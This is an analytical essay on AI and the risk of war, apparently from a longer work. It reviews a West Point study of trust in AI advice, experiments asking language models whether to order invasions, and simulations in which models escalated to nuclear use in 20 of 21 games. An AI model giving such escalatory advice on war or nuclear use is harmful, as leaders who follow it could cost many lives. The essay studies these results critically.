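A false report from an AI system can start a conflict only if people believe it, as American officers briefly did in the case of the Chinese ship in spring 2026. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how readily future officers accept advice from AI. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had attended university.

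Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23% instead, but cadets changed less often on either count. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% otherwise, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was human or an AI. The public changed about equally often regardless of the adviser's testing. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to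 a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI help officers judge when to trust a machine, though they say they cannot prove it. The raw rates also fit a simpler explanation, that the public was worse at the task and so had more reason to accept advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

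The study measures two opposite errors, *automation bias* (trusting a machine too much) and *algorithm aversion* (rejecting it when it is right). Algorithm aversion can also lead to deaths. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the USS Vincennes's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

More accurate AI may reduce the danger less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate. Suppose 10% of an AI system's reports are false and officers catch 80% of them, so that 2% of all reports are false and believed. If a better system produces only 2% false reports, but officers trust it so much that they catch just 20% of them, 1.6% of all reports are still false and believed. The share of reports that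 are false has fallen by four fifths, but the share that are false and believed has fallen by only one fifth.

Identifying an aircraft in a few seconds, with nothing at stake, is very different from deciding whether to attack a ship. A more realistic test would give teams of officers the same crisis, with half the teams advised by an AI system and half by a human analyst. If AI raised the share of teams that recommend strikes from 20% to 40%, a study would need about 80 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. At four officers per team, that is about 650 officers, compared with 28 players in the drone wargames.

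### Asking language models whether to invade

Experiments are much easier to run on language models than on officers. Governments may ask these models for advice, so the models' leanings could influence a decision. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate its willingness to order an invasion on a scale from 0 to 100.

Chupilkin ran a *conjoint experiment*, which varies several details at once to find out how much each one matters. The five scenarios were modelled on wars of this century, including a preemptive war and an attack on a self-governing island. Each scenario had seven details, each with two possible values. The chance of a quick victory, for instance, was either at most 30% or at least 70%. This gave 2⁷ = 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 in all, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

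The average score was 35, and 21% of the answers were above 50. High domestic support added 25.6 points and a high chance of victory added 22.9. The drawbacks had much smaller effects, with international condemnation lowering the score by 8.9 points, deaths among the invading troops by 7.6, economic damage by 6.5 and civilian deaths by 5.7. A closing window of opportunity, which is very important in theories of preventive war, added only 1.1 points.

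The results suggest how AI weapons and AI advisers might interact. If autonomous weapons turned a low chance of victory into a high one and cut the invader's expected deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, GPT-4o-mini's score would rise by about 30 points. The increase would matter only if a leader took the model's advice.

Chupilkin also gave one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, to four other models:

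| Change in the scenario | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 3.0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High domestic support | +26.4 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +18.7 | +13.5 |
| High chance of victory | +24.9 | +1.6 | +3.9 | −7.7 | +9.4 |
| Closing window of opportunity | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.5 | +19.3 | +1.8 |
| International condemnation | −8.5 | −2.3 | −9.6 | −7.6 | −6.6 |
| High deaths among own troops | −5.0 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −16.7 | −5.6 |
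| Average score | 32.7 | 2.1 | 26.5 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

The table only partly supports the paper's description of its results as remarkably consistent across models. Domestic support raised every model's score and condemnation lowered it. But a better chance of victory made Claude Sonnet 3.5 less willing to invade, and the models' average scores ranged from 2 to 39. A government that switched AI suppliers could therefore get different advice about the same war. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the numbers are out of date, but the method is easy to repeat.

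The pooled analysis includes 64,000 answers, but that number greatly overstates the amount of evidence. Running the same text 100 times shows how much a model's answers to that text vary, but not how it would respond to different wording or a different crisis.

Chupilkin also reports what looks like amplification. A high chance of victory added 30.9 points to the score when domestic support was high and only 14.8 when it was low. But the average scores imply that it raised the score from about 32 to 63 in the first case and from about 15 to 29 in the second, roughly doubling it both times. The costs also cut the score by about the same percentage whatever the level of support. As with data on real conflicts, the apparent amplification depends on the scale.

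### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out whole crises as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The powers were loosely based on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

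Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, with 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised them by up to three steps.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The one game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2. The crisis reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Full nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of those cases the accident rule had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

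The game's rules partly explain this. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that kept to conventional forces while its opponent used a nuclear weapon therefore lost territory. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count toward any victory condition. The 95% figure therefore describes how three models play a game that rewards escalation, and is not an estimate of how often leaders with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons.

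Whether the scenario had a deadline also greatly affected the results. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models without a deadline and won three-quarters of its games with one. This difference is larger than most effects a researcher would hope to measure, so a study that used only one type of scenario could find either that the model always loses or that it usually wins. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with statistical confidence.

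### How far a simulated crisis resembles a real one

Simulations can be compared with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945. Payne suggests that this record may be too short to show how strong the nuclear taboo is, and that we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use. A short record does limit what we can conclude, but twenty comparable crises without nuclear use would be enough to rule out a rate above about 14%, far below the 95% in the simulations. Payne's second point would apply to a nuclear war that left nobody to record it, but not to a single tactical strike.

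High rates of escalation have appeared in at least one other game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation in which five models handled a 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 options. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

Models may escalate in wargames partly because the games are abstract. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites Emery's hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation because they hide the ethical consequences of conflict. If this is right, human players should also escalate more in abstract games. Researchers could test this by running abstract and realistic versions of the same crisis with both people and models.

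Comparing people and models under the same rules is more informative than looking at models alone, because any bias in the rules affects both. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. That is good evidence that the models of the time differed from human experts. To conclude that AI makes war more likely, we must also assume that leaders would follow a model's advice over their own more cautious judgement. The West Point experiment measured whether people follow a model's advice over their own judgement, but only for pictures of aircraft.

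### Eleven experts and a century of conflict

Researchers can also ask experts to put numbers on an effect that no single study can measure. The best precedent came out of the long dispute over climate and civil war. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, questioned 11 experts who had reached different conclusions about it. They proceeded as follows:

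1. The organisers considered about 65 researchers and invited 12, chosen to cover a wide range of disciplines and of views on climate and conflict. Eleven accepted.
2. The experts helped to draft the questions and read a briefing book of the relevant research.
3. The organisers interviewed each expert alone for six to eight hours. They asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, and had the experts explain how they might be wrong.
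4. The group met for two days to discuss the biggest disagreements.
5. Each expert then went back over the estimates and could change them.

Interviewing experts individually first keeps a confident colleague from influencing everyone's initial estimates. The results also list each expert's estimates separately, so readers can see the disagreement and not just an average.

The experts' best estimates of how much conflict risk climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%, and every expert's range of plausible values included 10%. They ranked climate low on a list of 16 causes of conflict, well behind poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence, and considered its influence the most uncertain. On average, they put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C were between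 10% and 50%.

These numbers can't serve as a starting estimate for AI and war. The panel considered only conflict within countries, because it judged that the causes of different kinds of violence differ too much. Mach and colleagues also defined risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so climate could influence it by making a war longer or deadlier. The influence could also reduce the risk rather than raise it. If AI influenced 10% of the risk of war, but raised the risk in half of those cases and lowered it equally in the other half, the number of wars would not change.

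The geographer Mike Hulme raises another objection in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, arguing that the study doesn't separate climate from climate change. The experts considered droughts, heatwaves and El Niño together with long-term trends, so their estimate for the past century doesn't show how much of the effect came from human-caused warming and how much from droughts that would have happened anyway. The difference matters for policy because cutting emissions addresses only the first, while reducing poverty or strengthening governments makes societies less sensitive to both.

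The objection is sound, but Hulme's summary of the result as around 5%, with a range of 3% to 20%, combines answers to two different questions. The experts' best estimates of the share of risk that climate had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%. Their average estimate of the share of conflicts in which climate had substantially raised the risk was 5%.

### What a panel on AI would need

A question about "the influence of AI" could easily be blurred in the same way, since it could cover everything from Aegis, which was already identifying aircraft in 1988, to today's language models. A panel would need a precise alternative to compare with, such as a world in which military use of AI stays at its 2026 level. Its members could then estimate how many interstate conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year will begin over the next ten years, and how many would begin in that other world. An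 expert who answered 23 and 20 would be estimating a 15% increase.

The panel should consider the ways AI could raise the risk separately from the ways it could lower it, and hostile pairs of states separately from friendly ones. It should include sceptics. The four RAND researchers who concluded that AI probably won't cause the next big war gave an informal expert judgement, but they work at one organisation and considered only major wars.

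The main weakness of such a panel would be how little evidence it had. The climate experts could draw on dozens of studies of past conflicts, while the AI experts would rely mostly on arguments, wargames and a few incidents. If the AI experts had all read the same few papers, close agreement among them would show little more than their shared reading.

Forecasting tournaments score people on how well their probabilities match what happens, which helps show whose forecasts to trust. Because wars are rare, scoring forecasts of them takes a long time. Suppose one forecaster gives hostile pairs of states a 0.5% chance of conflict each year and another gives them 0.6%. By the statistical power formula used earlier, it would take about 215 expected conflicts, or 43,000 pair-years, to tell reliably which is right. Forecasters could build a record faster on militarized disputes or crises, but it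 would help identify good forecasters of war only if skill at predicting those events carries over.

Tournaments could also ask conditional questions, such as how likely a dispute between two states is if one of them doubles its computing power, and how likely it is if that state does not. Rivalry would confound the answers, as it confounds historical data, unless the question specified a cause unrelated to rivalry, such as a factory fire that prevented the doubling.

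### Multiplying the steps to war

Risk decomposition splits the path to war into steps, estimates each one and multiplies them, as Kempkey and colleagues do for smaller wars that draw in great powers. They also have a second model, for indirect effects, in which many small wars make great powers more hostile to each other:

risk = (effect of instability) × (rate of great-power crises) × (chance that a crisis becomes a war)

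The first term is a multiplier. A value of 1 means that smaller wars leave great-power relations unchanged, and a value of 1.2 means that those wars raise the existing risk by a fifth. Kempkey and colleagues take the other two terms as given and, as in their first model, judge the direction of the change but not its size. They state their confidence using the British intelligence scale, which assigns probability ranges to phrases such as "highly likely".

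The approach makes hidden assumptions visible. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. This could mean that the risk was close to zero or, as Kempkey and colleagues argue, that the pressure to escalate was high and de-escalation kept succeeding. American early-warning systems, for example, produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. The record cannot settle the matter, because if there were 40 proxy conflicts and none led to a superpower war, the true risk per conflict could still have been anything up to about 7%.

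If wars were avoided mainly through de-escalation, a small change in its success rate can greatly change the risk of war. Suppose it succeeds 98% of the time and AI lowers this to 96%, perhaps by giving leaders less time to decide. Failures would double from 2% to 4%, and so would the total risk of war from this route.

Multiplying average probabilities can also give the wrong risk when the steps depend on each other. Kempkey and colleagues point out that great powers deeply involved in a proxy war may also build in more ways to deny their role, which reduces escalation. Suppose half of all small wars have a 10% chance of drawing in great powers and a 50% chance of then escalating, and the other half have the reverse. The combined risk is 5% in every war, but multiplying the two averages, 30% and 30%, gives 9%. The model also treats its pathways as separate. If they reinforce each other,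 it understates the total, and if one cause, such as the spread of AI, drives several of them, it may count the same effect more than once.

Experiments can also inform the estimates in a decomposition. For a false AI report to start a war, the system must produce one, officers must believe it, a leader must act on it, and the other side must fight back. The West Point experiment provides evidence about the second step, and the drone wargames provide evidence about the last. But multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine.

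The least certain step usually accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate. If one step could be off by a factor of ten and the other three by a factor of two each, their product could be off by a factor of about 13. Measuring the other three perfectly would reduce that factor only to ten, while narrowing the least certain step to a factor of three would reduce it to about five. For false reports, the least certain step is probably what leaders do with a report their officers believe, so an experiment with people who have held high office would add more than another experiment with cadets.
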